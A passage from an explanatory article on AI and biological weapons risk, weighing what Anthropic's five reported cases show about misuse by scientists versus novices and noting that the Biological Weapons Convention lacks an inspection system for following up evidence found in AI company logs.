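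Anthropic's five cases are closer to what Lentzos describes, since all of them involved working scientists. But they can't show that novices are a smaller danger, because Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples rather than as a representative sample, and a novice with no institution or grant would leave different traces.

If a government found convincing evidence of a weapons program in an AI company's logs, it would have no standing team of international inspectors to send, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system like the one for chemical weapons. A member can, however, take a complaint to the UN Security Council. A UN working group on strengthening the convention is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*. Better inspections would help settle such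 cases only if the company holding the logs was willing to tell inspectors where to look.
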